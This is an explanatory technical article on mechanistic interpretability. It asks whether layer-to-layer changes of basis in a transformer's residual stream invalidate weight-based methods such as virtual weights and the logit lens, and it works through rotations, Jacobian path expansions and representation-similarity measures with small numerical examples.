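# Does a change of basis across layers undermine weight-based interpretability of transformers?

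## What is weight-based interpretability and what does it assume about a transformer's layers?

Weight-based interpretability is a set of methods for explaining a neural network from its parameters, the numbers it learns in training, without recording what the network does on particular inputs. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Much of this work studies transformers, the architecture of today's large language models.

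Every layer of a transformer takes its input from one running vector and adds its output to the same vector. A matrix from layer 3 and a matrix from layer 20 therefore have matching dimensions, so we can multiply them. The product is meaningful only if the two layers use the vector in the same way.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column for each token in the vocabulary. For each position in the text, the model looks up the token's column, a vector of $d$ numbers. In the largest GPT-2, $d$ is 1,600. Some models then add a vector that encodes the position, while others introduce position information in the attention step.

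This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector to which every layer adds. Write $x^l$ for its state at one position after layer $l$. Each layer updates it in two steps, an attention step and a step through a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

$$\hat{x}^l = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x^{l-1}), \qquad x^l = \hat{x}^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{x}^l)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and layers affect one another only through it. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. What a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer cancels it. Space in the stream is scarce because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway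 through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. The paper also reports hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by reading the information along a direction and writing its negative.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head has four matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ map the stream down to a small number of dimensions $d_{head}$, often 64 or 128, and $W_O$ maps back up to $d$. The query-key matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ determines how much a head reads from each position. The score between position $i$ and a position $j$ at or before it is $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$, divided by a constant, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The output-value matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what information the head moves. The head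 adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the stream at position $i$.

The MLP works on each position separately. Its neuron $k$ has an input vector $w_{in,k}$, which is row $k$ of the matrix $W_{in}$, and an output vector $w_{out,k}$, which is column $k$ of $W_{out}$. The dot product of the input vector with the stream goes through a nonlinear function $g$, and the result sets how much of the output vector the layer adds:

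$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\, g(W_{in}\, x) = \sum_k g(w_{in,k} \cdot x)\, w_{out,k}$$

Many newer models use a gated version, in which each neuron has two input vectors and still only one output vector.

The model normalises the stream before each of these steps. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the $d$ numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows how to fold the learned scale and offset into the next matrix, and from here on $W_{in}$, $W_{QK}$ and the rest stand for the folded matrices. This leaves only the division, which depends on the input but multiplies the whole vector by one number and so doesn't change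 its direction.

After the last layer $L$, a final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turn the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

| Symbol | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $x^l$ | $d$ | residual stream at one position after layer $l$ |
| $W_E$ | $d \times n_{vocab}$ | embedding matrix, one column per token |
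| $W_{QK}$ | $d \times d$ | where an attention head looks |
| $W_{OV}$ | $d \times d$ | what an attention head moves |
| $W_{in}$ | $d_{mlp} \times d$ | input vectors of the MLP neurons, as rows |
| $W_{out}$ | $d \times d_{mlp}$ | output vectors of the MLP neurons, as columns |
| $W_U$ | $n_{vocab} \times d$ | unembedding matrix, one row per token |

States are column vectors throughout, as in the 2021 framework. Ferrando and colleagues use row vectors, so their products run in the opposite order.

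### Bases and changes of basis

A basis is a set of directions that combine in exactly one way to make each vector in a space. A vector's coordinates are the amounts of each direction needed to make it. In a plane, the usual basis is one arrow pointing right and one pointing up, so the vector (3, 1) is three steps right and one step up.

A change of basis replaces the state $x$ with $Rx$, where $R$ is an invertible matrix, and every component that reads the state must change to match if its output is to stay the same. Suppose that a network with a two-dimensional stream stores "this noun is plural" along (1, 0) and "this text is French" along (0, 1). The state (3, 1) then stands for strongly plural and slightly French, and a later component can read the plural value, 3, by taking the dot product of the state with (1, 0). Rotating the state a quarter turn anticlockwise gives (−1, 3). The rotation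 loses no information, because it can be reversed, but a component that still uses (1, 0) now gets −1, the French value with its sign flipped. It must use (0, 1) to get 3.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer behaves exactly as before if one applies the same rotation to the residual stream at every layer and adjusts every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match. They say the stream has no privileged basis, because nothing in the architecture makes its individual coordinates meaningful. (MLP neurons differ, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.) The rotation also leaves the product of a reading matrix and a writing matrix unchanged, because the writer's rotation cancels against the reader's inverse rotation: $(W_{in} R^{-1})(R\, W_{out}) = W_{in} W_{out}$. A change of basis is a problem for weight-based interpretability only if the directions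 that carry a given piece of information differ between layers.

### Why read the weights

The usual way to study a network is to run it on many inputs, record the activations (the vectors it computes on the way) and look for patterns in them. This has produced many findings, but they depend on the inputs. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, note that running a large model takes a lot of computation and that an interpretation drawn from one set of texts may not carry over to others. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, raise the same concern about work on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. An earlier method described CLIP's attention heads from their activations on a large image collection, so its descriptions inherited whatever biases the collection had. Their own method needs no images. It factors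 each head's output-value matrix into pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes, and matches each direction to a list of concepts expressed in words.

A more ambitious reason to read the weights is that the resulting description would hold for every input, including those that nobody thought to test. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call this kind of description global, or context-independent. Olah (2022) points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their dimension, so no sample comes near to covering them. A programmer who reverse-engineers a compiled program faces the same problem and solves it by reading the code, which is finite, as a network's parameters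 are. The alternative in current use is the attribution graph, a diagram of how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat the step from such graphs to global analysis as a central unsolved problem.

Activations can also be misleading about where in a model an ability is implemented. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Weight Patching* that a component may look decisive because it gathers and amplifies signals from earlier layers, even though its own parameters do little to implement the ability.

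It usually isn't possible to say what a single number in a weight matrix is for. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on MLP weights by setting one weight at a time to zero, having a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered, and checking the rule on fresh text. In a transformer whose training had forced about 99% of weights to zero, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Interpreting the weights of ordinary models therefore has to rely on whole vectors and products of matrices.

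Even then, reading the weights has limits. The query-key matrix gives the score between two positions, but the softmax divides attention among all the earlier positions, so how much one token receives depends on the others in the text. Similarly, a neuron's output vector shows what the neuron would add, but whether the neuron adds it depends on the input. More fundamentally, Olah argues that a parameter describes how one activation affects another, so we can understand it only if we know what both activations represent.

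### Two ways of reading weights

The final state of the residual stream is a sum, and the unembedding matrix is linear, so the logits are a sum as well. Leaving aside the final normalisation, which rescales everything by a common factor, each component makes its own additive contribution to every token's score. For an MLP neuron with output vector $v$, the contribution per unit of activation is

$$W_U\, v$$

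This is a list of $n_{vocab}$ numbers, one per token, and the analyst looks at which tokens score highest. If they are all names of months, the analyst would naturally conclude that the neuron promotes months. An input vector $w$ can be read similarly using the embedding matrix, since $W_E^T w$ shows which tokens' embeddings it responds to. In GPT-2, both readings use the same matrix, which serves for embedding and unembedding. Dar and colleagues extend the idea to all the attention and MLP weights, at every depth, because they view a transformer as operating throughout in one linear space whose natural coordinates are the vocabulary.

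The other family connects components to each other instead of to words. Take the state that layer $m$ reads and write it out as the sum of everything that earlier layers have added. Multiplying by $W_{in}^m$ then gives one term for each earlier component, and for the MLP in layer $l$ the term is its vector of neuron activations multiplied by

$$W_{in}^m\, W_{out}^l$$

Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights, and they act like a direct connection between two layers, however many layers lie between. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the dot product of neuron $j$'s input vector in the later layer with neuron $k$'s output vector in the earlier one. A large positive entry means that the earlier neuron pushes the later one towards firing, and an entry of zero means that the earlier neuron has no direct effect on the later one. The same products can be computed for attention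 heads, but a head has three sets of input weights, so an earlier component can affect where the head attends (through $W_Q$ and $W_K$) or what information it moves (through $W_V$).

The simplest virtual weight is the product $W_U W_E$, which links each input token to each output token with no layer in between. It can only help predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The vocabulary reading $W_U v$ is also a virtual weight, with the unembedding matrix as its reader.

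This algebra is exact except for the rescaling by the normalisation. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a small transformer without normalisation, so every such path in it is a fixed product of matrices. But the algebra covers only the direct path, on which a later component reads a vector as it was written. The layers in between also read that vector and write outputs that depend on it, which the product leaves out.

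### The logit lens and the shared assumption

The idea of applying the unembedding matrix in the middle of a network became popular through a blog post. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, took the states of the 48-layer GPT-2 after intermediate layers and treated each one as if it were the last:

$$\mathrm{logits}^l = W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(x^l)$$

where Norm is the final normalisation. This is the logit lens. The early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, often of the right part of speech, and the guesses then converged on the model's actual prediction, in many cases well before the end. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for instance, an intermediate layer's best guess was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". The logit lens reads activations, so it does need inputs. It matters for weights because it was early evidence that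 intermediate layers already use something like the output's coordinates, and Dar and colleagues start from that observation when they project parameters.

The post also explains why the logit lens might have failed. A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector arbitrarily at every layer. It would lose no information, but the logit lens would show gibberish. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why training does not produce such a model. Each layer computes $x + f(x)$, so it leaves the vector unchanged when $f$ outputs zero, but it has to learn a specific $f$ to rotate it. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons suggest that layers tend to keep the same basis, but neither rules out a gradual rotation over dozens of layers.

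Vocabulary readings, virtual weights and the logit lens all depend on the assumption that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at the layer that writes it and at the layer, or the unembedding matrix, that reads it. Sun and colleagues state this as a premise, calling the stream a common coordinate system for activations and parameters. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found early signs against it, reporting that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also reports that even where the lens seems to work, its outputs are hard to interpret because of "representational drift", a change in how the model represents features from one layer to another.

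In the two-dimensional example, an early neuron that writes "plural" along (1, 0) and a late neuron that detects it along (0, 1) have a virtual weight of exactly zero. If layers in between carry the information from one direction to the other, the two neurons are still connected, but anyone who reads the weights will miss the connection. The opposite error is also possible, where two neurons have a large virtual weight because their directions match in coordinates, even though those directions no longer have the same meaning. How far anyone can trust an explanation read from the weights depends on how often these errors occur in trained models, which readings they affect, and whether a translation between layers can correct them without adding something the model does not compute.

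## What can a change of basis mean when every layer adds to the same vector?

In a network whose layers replace their input, every layer can have its own coordinates. One layer's output matrix can apply a rotation and the next layer's input matrix can reverse it, without changing the function the network computes. A transformer instead adds each layer's output to that layer's input, which a skip connection carries past the layer. A vector that layer 3 writes along some direction still lies along that direction at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it. It is therefore not obvious how the basis could change at all.

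### One rotation for the whole network

One rotation applied to every state and every matrix still has no effect when there are skip connections, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles, so that its transpose $Q^T$ undoes it. A layer that used to write $F(x)$ now writes $QF(x)$, and the new state is

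$$Qx + QF(x) = Q\,(x + F(x))$$

This is the old result in the new coordinates, and the same step works for every later layer.

Normalisation limits which changes of basis leave the model's outputs unchanged. RMSNorm divides the state by a multiple of its length. A rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. A general invertible matrix would change the outputs, because it scales the lengths of different states by different factors. The mean subtraction in layer normalisation is an obstacle even for rotations, because it removes the state's component along a fixed direction, (1, 1, …, 1). *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) shows how to move that subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which leaves only the division.

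Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the prediction in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a language model with 200 million parameters and a form of RMSNorm. They multiplied all its matrices by a random rotation or its transpose. The test loss, about 3.02 before the change, moved by much less than it does between models trained from different random seeds. Training doesn't settle on a particular basis for the whole network either, so the basis is arbitrary in practice as well as in theory. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), the rotation that relates copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds is about as far from the identity as a random one.

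### A separate rotation at each layer

Suppose now that each layer has its own rotation, so that the state after layer $l$ becomes $\tilde{x}^l = Q_l x^l$. Substituting this into the update $x^l = x^{l-1} + F^l(x^{l-1})$ gives

$$\tilde{x}^l = Q_l Q_{l-1}^T\, \tilde{x}^{l-1} + Q_l F^l(x^{l-1})$$

The layer's output matrix can absorb the $Q_l$ in the last term. The skip connection, which is the other term, now has to multiply the old state by $Q_l Q_{l-1}^T$. A standard transformer has no matrix on its skip connection, so the equation holds for it only if the rotations $Q_l$ and $Q_{l-1}$ are equal.

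Ashkboos and colleagues compress models by rotating the states so that the least-used directions come last, then deleting those directions from the weights. They had planned to use one rotation throughout, but found that the signals at different blocks (a block is one attention step or one MLP) "were not aligned", so they gave each block its own. To keep these rotations from changing the model's outputs, they had to insert a new matrix on every skip connection. These matrices do not merge into the existing weights, so they add some computation each time the model runs.

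The rotations in SliceGPT come from principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. These can change even when every feature stays in the same direction. Suppose the states have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and a later layer adds an independent signal with variance 9 along the second axis. The direction of greatest variance switches from the first axis to the second, but everything stored along the first axis is still there. SliceGPT therefore shows that the directions of greatest variance differ between layers, but not that layers store the same information in different directions.

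In another experiment, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a transformer with a different fixed random rotation at every point where a layer reads from the stream or writes to it, and it performed as well as the ordinary model. The rotations sit between the stream and the layers, not on the skip connection, so the result doesn't show that layers can have unrelated bases without hurting performance. Multiplying each rotation into the neighbouring weight matrix gives an ordinary transformer with one stream, and virtual weights computed from the multiplied matrices are as meaningful as in any other model.

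Without a matrix on the skip connection, a layer can change the basis only through what it adds. To rotate the state $x$ by $Q$, it would have to output $Qx - x$, which subtracts the old vector and adds the rotated one. If $Q$ rotates every direction by an angle $\theta$, this output is $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times as long as the state, which is about half as long for 30 degrees and 1.41 times as long for 90 degrees. An MLP would need at least $d$ neurons to do this, a quarter of the usual number. It also couldn't do it exactly, because it reads the normalised state, so its output doesn't scale with the state's length as $Qx - x$ does.

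A partial turn requires a layer to add less to the vector than a full turn does. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) finds partial turns in 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2. He approximates each layer's output by a linear function $Ax$, so the whole layer maps $x$ to $(I + A)x$. Any invertible matrix is the product of an orthogonal matrix and a symmetric one that only stretches, and Oskin takes the orthogonal factor of $I + A$ as the layer's turn. A symmetric $A$ would stretch the space without turning it, but trained layers are not symmetric, partly because they read with one matrix and write with another. In Oskin's models, the directions of many concepts turn together from layer to layer. The last few MLPs mostly write the final prediction as new content, so it doesn't come from turning those directions towards the unembedding's directions.

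### Five kinds of drift

*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) defines a representation as a collection of features expressed in an arbitrary basis. When the vectors differ between two layers, the layers may represent the same features in different directions, or they may represent different features. Papers on transformers use "drift" for both cases and for other, largely unrelated changes.

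| Change between layers | Does a feature's direction move? | Simplest map that undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the mean | No | A constant vector |
| Growth of the norm | No | A scalar |
| Outlier dimensions | No | A rescaling of a few coordinates, plus a constant |
| Change in the subspaces used | No | None, if the later features are new |
| Re-encoding | Yes | A rotation or a general affine map, in some cases none |

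A change of basis can refer to a shift in the mean of the state. The outputs of later layers usually have a nonzero average, but the logit lens treats it as zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* points out that the end of the network may rely on that average as a constant offset, and that adding a learned constant to the state supplies it. The shift doesn't affect virtual weights, which compare only directions.

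*Growth of the norm.* States tend to get longer as layers add to them. In Oskin's models the norm grows by a factor of 1.74 over the last few layers, whereas a rotation would leave it unchanged. Normalisation divides this growth out each time a layer reads the state. A vector written early keeps its length while the state grows, so a late reader receives less of it than an early reader would. For a single reader on a single input, all direct contributions are divided by the same number, so their relative sizes don't change. Comparing readers at different depths requires knowing the divisor for each.

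In large transformers, a few coordinates, called outlier dimensions, take values up to 20 times larger than any other. They are unevenly spread across layers, so a method that relies on one can fail at layers where it is missing. A diagonal matrix can shrink or enlarge them, but a rotation only moves them. An arbitrary basis would spread a large feature over all the coordinates, so outliers are an exception to the rule that individual coordinates mean nothing. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspect that Adam, the usual training algorithm, causes outliers because it scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Their model with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers performed normally and had no special coordinates in the stream, so outliers look like a by-product of training that the model doesn't need.

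*Change in the subspaces used.* Later layers may write in directions that were nearly empty before. The old features stay where they were, so anything that reads them needs no correction. No map can recover the new features from the earlier state unless that state already determines them. For instance, if an attention head copies a name from another position, the state at this position may have held no trace of the name before that.

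*Re-encoding* is the only one of the five that changes the direction carrying a given piece of information, so it is basis drift in the strict sense. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 models and found that a concept's direction turns substantially while the model assembles the concept over several layers, and then settles. A rotation can undo re-encoding if all the features keep their lengths and the angles between them. A general linear map can also undo changes to lengths and angles, provided that the layer changes the features in the same way on every input and keeps them distinguishable. If a layer moves a feature on some inputs but not others, no single map fits both cases.

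An affine map can add a constant, multiply by a scalar, rescale individual coordinates and rotate, all at once. So when a trained affine translator works well, that doesn't show which of these operations were needed.

### A worked example

Take a stream with two dimensions, with $e_1 = (1, 0)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1)$. Layer 1 writes the feature "this noun is plural" along $e_1$. Layer 2 has one neuron, with input vector $e_1$ and output vector $(-0.9, 0.9)$, so it removes nine tenths of the feature from $e_1$ and writes the same amount along $e_2$. For now, let the neuron be linear. The matrix $J$ describes how layer 2's output responds to its input, and $I + J$ describes how the whole state changes:

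$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -0.9 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I + J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A write of $(1, 0)$ comes out of layer 2 as $(0.1, 0.9)$. Suppose layer 3 has two neurons, one reading along $e_1$ and the other along $e_2$.

| Neuron in layer 3 | Direct effect (virtual weight) | Effect through layer 2 | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads along $e_1$ | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
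| Reads along $e_2$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The second neuron in layer 3 receives nine times as much of the plural feature as the first. An analyst who looks only at the virtual weights between layers 1 and 3 would conclude that the first neuron detects plurals and the second ignores them, because those weights correctly give the direct effects but leave out the effect through layer 2. The effect through layer 2 can also be calculated from the weights, and adding it gives the exact total. Layer 1's output has a virtual weight of 1 with the neuron in layer 2, which has virtual weights of −0.9 and 0.9 with the neurons in layer 3. Multiplying along each chain gives the numbers in the middle column.

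Layer 2 turns $e_1$ by 84 degrees and leaves $e_2$ where it was, so its change is not a rotation. Oskin's method would report the orthogonal factor of $I + J$, a 39-degree rotation that doesn't describe what happens to either direction. If the plural feature has value $a$ and $e_2$ already carried another feature with value $b$, the state after layer 2 is $(0.1a,\ 0.9a + b)$, and a neuron reading along $e_2$ gets a mixture of the two features.

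A linear map can still separate the two values, since the inverse of $I + J$ exists:

$$(I + J)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ -9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

It recovers $a$ by multiplying what remains along $e_1$ by ten, which also multiplies any noise there by ten. If layer 2 had moved the entire feature, both values would lie along $e_2$ and no map could separate them.

Real neurons are not linear. Suppose layer 2's neuron uses ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, and layer 1 writes a negative value along $e_1$ for singular nouns. The neuron then moves the feature to $e_2$ when the noun is plural and does nothing when it is singular. The same weights therefore produce $I + J$ for plural nouns and the identity for singular ones.

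### Paths through the layers

The example extends to any number of layers. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, work out the general case in order to interpret the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds, a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Number the blocks in order, counting attention and MLP steps separately, and let $J^k$ be the Jacobian of block $k$: the matrix of derivatives of what the block writes with respect to the state it reads. A small change $v$ to the state after block $l$ reaches the final state as

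$$(I + J^L) \cdots (I + J^{l+2})(I + J^{l+1})\, v$$

For two blocks, multiplying out the brackets gives

$$(I + J^3)(I + J^2) = I + J^2 + J^3 + J^3 J^2$$

Each term is a path from input to output. The identity term is the direct path, which carries $v$ to the end unchanged. In the term $J^2$, block 2 reads $v$ and its response goes straight to the end. In $J^3 J^2$, block 3 reads block 2's response. The number of terms doubles with every block, so a network with $L$ blocks has $2^L$ paths, as *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) notes. The 48-layer GPT-2 has 96 blocks, so it has about $8 \times 10^{28}$ paths.

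Lee and colleagues observe that applying the unembedding matrix directly to $v$ keeps only the identity term. In the example, the logit lens would list the tokens that match $e_1$, although most of the feature leaves layer 2 along $e_2$. Applying the logit lens to a whole state instead of a single direction also leaves out the later layers, because it sets their outputs to zero.

The number of omitted paths doesn't show how much they matter. Elhage and colleagues used the expansion on small transformers with attention but no MLPs or normalisation, where it is exact once the attention patterns are fixed. They measured the importance of longer paths by running a two-layer model several times with its recorded attention patterns. In each run they replaced every head's output with the one saved from the previous run, which limits how many heads a path can pass through. Paths through two heads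 reduced the loss only slightly. They expected such paths to matter more in larger models, and their test left out how one head changes where another attends.

In larger models the blocks' responses are substantial. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes exact derivatives for three models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and subtracts the identity to isolate each layer's own response. In Llama, the ratio of that response to the full derivative falls from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones. The response is asymmetric at every depth, but the later layers look nearly symmetric, as if they hardly turned the state, mainly because the identity makes up more of the full derivative there.

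The product of Jacobians holds only for small changes. For a change $v$ of any size, write $x'$ for the states of the changed run and $x$ for those of the original. Then

$$x'^L - x^L = v + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} \left[ F^k(x'^{k-1}) - F^k(x^{k-1}) \right]$$

Direct and mediated effects therefore always sum to the exact answer. But for a large change, the terms in brackets no longer reduce to products of fixed matrices, and running the network twice is the reliable way to compute them. *Jet Expansions* approximates such responses more closely by adding higher-order derivatives to the logit lens.

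### Additive but not linear

Elhage and colleagues (2021) describe the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure". John Hewitt objects in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the stream isn't linear with respect to anything useful. A late state is the unweighted sum of everything that earlier blocks wrote. But adding a vector $v$ at an early layer doesn't change the late state by $v$, or even by a simple function of $v$, as it would if the stream were linear in a useful sense. Every later block reads a different state and writes something different, because of the MLP's nonlinearity, normalisation, and attention to other positions.

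Hewitt adds that a network with no skip connections is linear in the same sense, because its latest state is also a weighted sum of all the blocks' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest and zero on the rest. He concludes that the architecture gives no reason to trust the logit lens or steering (adding a vector to change what a model does), and that such methods have to be judged by their results. He accepts that the logarithms of the model's output probabilities are linear in the last layer's state, up to a normalising constant. He also thinks skip connections may make it easier to learn functions for which additive changes happen to work.

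The ReLU neuron example supports Hewitt on the main point, since an analyst couldn't learn from the skip connections that plural nouns end up along $e_2$. His comparison with a network without skip connections is less convincing. In that network, an early write reaches a later layer only through every block in between, so the expansion is the single product $J^L \cdots J^{l+1}$ and has no identity term. A transformer has a direct path only because the weights in its sum are ones instead of zeros, and a virtual weight measures exactly that path. Under Hewitt's argument, the virtual weight is still a valid measure of the direct effect, but an analyst can't assume without further evidence that the direct effect resembles the total effect.

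Whether blocks write linearly depends on where the model normalises. He also denies that they do, but his formula for the MLP normalises its output, which makes the contribution a nonlinear function of the neurons' activations. Most current language models normalise the input instead, so the neurons' contributions are added to the stream unscaled, and the normalisation affects only later reads, including the final read by the unembedding matrix.

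Even so, it can distort a direct effect considerably. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, calculated in two ways how much each attention head in the smallest GPT-2 directly contributes to the score of the correct next token. The common shortcut keeps the divisor $\sigma$ from the original run. The alternative deletes the head's output $c$ from the final state $r$ and normalises again, with a new divisor $\sigma'$. Leaving out the mean subtraction and the learned scale and offset, the second calculation gives

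$$\frac{r}{\sigma} - \frac{r - c}{\sigma'} = \frac{c}{\sigma} + (r - c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right)$$

before multiplication by $W_U$. The shortcut keeps only $c/\sigma$. The other term is there because deleting one head rescales everything else in the state. On average the two results differed by 49% of the size of the effect. Which one is right depends on the purpose: with $\sigma$ held fixed, the contributions of all components add up to the model's actual scores, whereas the second calculation shows the direct effect of removing one of them.

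Baroni and colleagues then replaced the varying divisor with a constant and fine-tuned the model to work without it. The difference fell to zero, and the same procedure worked on all four sizes of GPT-2 with only a small increase in loss on most test sets. They also tried attribution patching, which uses derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing part of the model's internal state. Unlike the calculation for single heads, this estimate includes mediated paths, and it was no more accurate in the model without normalisation. They attribute the remaining errors to other nonlinear parts of the transformer, so Hewitt's objection still applies to mediated paths even when every direct path is exactly linear.

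## How can one tell a change of basis from a change of content?

A map between two layers can correct for old information that has moved to new directions, but it cannot supply new information.

The methods for telling a change of basis from a change of content start from the same data. A researcher runs the model on $n$ tokens and collects their states in two matrices, $X$ for the earlier layer and $Y$ for the later one. Each row is a token and each column is a coordinate, so a linear map now multiplies from the right. The researcher then subtracts each column's mean to remove any constant shift between the layers. From here on, $X$ and $Y$ refer to these centered matrices.

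### What leaves each measure unchanged

| Measure | Formula | Changes that don't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate cosine | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$ | Scaling |
| Covariance similarity | $\frac{\langle X^TX,\ Y^TY\rangle}{\lVert X^TX\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^TY\rVert_F}$ | Scaling, shuffling the tokens |
| Canonical correlation (CCA) | $\frac{1}{d}\lVert Q_Y^T Q_X\rVert_*$ | Any invertible linear map |
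| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | $\frac{\lVert Y^TX\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^TX\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^TY\rVert_F}$ | Scaling, rotation |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | $\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert Y^TX\rVert_*$ | Rotation |

Here $\langle A, B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of $A$'s squared entries. $\lVert A\rVert_*$ is the sum of $A$'s singular values, which are the factors by which $A$ stretches space along its main axes. The columns of $Q_X$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the column space of $X$. "Scaling" means multiplying all the states by one positive number. Identical states score 1 on the first four measures and 0 on the Procrustes distance.

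The cosine and the covariance similarity compare each coordinate in one layer with the same coordinate in the other. CCA, CKA and the Procrustes distance don't depend on coordinates matching. CCA finds one direction in each layer such that the tokens' values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search, with each new direction uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for comparing networks. CKA takes the dot product between every pair of tokens at each layer and compares the two tables of dot products, which a rotation doesn't change. The Procrustes distance is the squared distance that remains between $X$ and $Y$ after $X$ is rotated, and reflected if that helps, to fit $Y$ as closely as possible.

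A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Take four tokens whose states record a plural value and a French value: (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Now change the states in one of three ways:

- Rotate them by 90 degrees, which gives (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0).
- Stretch the French axis fourfold, so that the last two tokens become (0, 4) and (0, −4).
- Replace the French values with those of an unrelated feature, which gives (2, 1), (−2, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1).

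| Measure | Rotated | Stretched | Feature replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate cosine | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Covariance similarity | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 18 | 6 |

After the rotation, every token's state is perpendicular to its old state, but CKA and CCA are both exactly 1. A high CKA between two layers is therefore not evidence that they use the same directions, which a virtual weight or a vocabulary reading requires. A low CKA also doesn't show that information has changed. The stretch loses no information and moves neither feature, yet CKA is lower after it than after the replacement, which destroys one of the two features.

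### The ladder of fits

A single score combines several kinds of change. To separate them, one can predict $Y$ from $X$ with increasingly flexible maps and record how much each one improves the prediction. The first map is the identity, which leaves the earlier state unchanged. The second multiplies it by one number, the third also allows a rotation, and the fourth allows any linear map. Adding back the column means makes the last fit affine. All of these fits have exact solutions. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard method for finding the best rotation, which is to compute the singular value decomposition $X^TY = USV^T$ and take $UV^T$. Ordinary least squares gives the best linear map.

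In the four-token example, the fits leave these shares of the variation in $Y$ unexplained:

| Fit | Rotated | Stretched | Feature replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 200% | 45% | 50% |
| Scaling | 100% | 36% | 47% |
| Rotation and scaling | 0% | 36% | 47% |
| Any linear map | 0% | 0% | 33% |

An unexplained share above 100% means the prediction is worse than predicting the mean for every token. This can happen when the map is too restricted. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) notes that the explained share has no lower limit even for a Procrustes fit.

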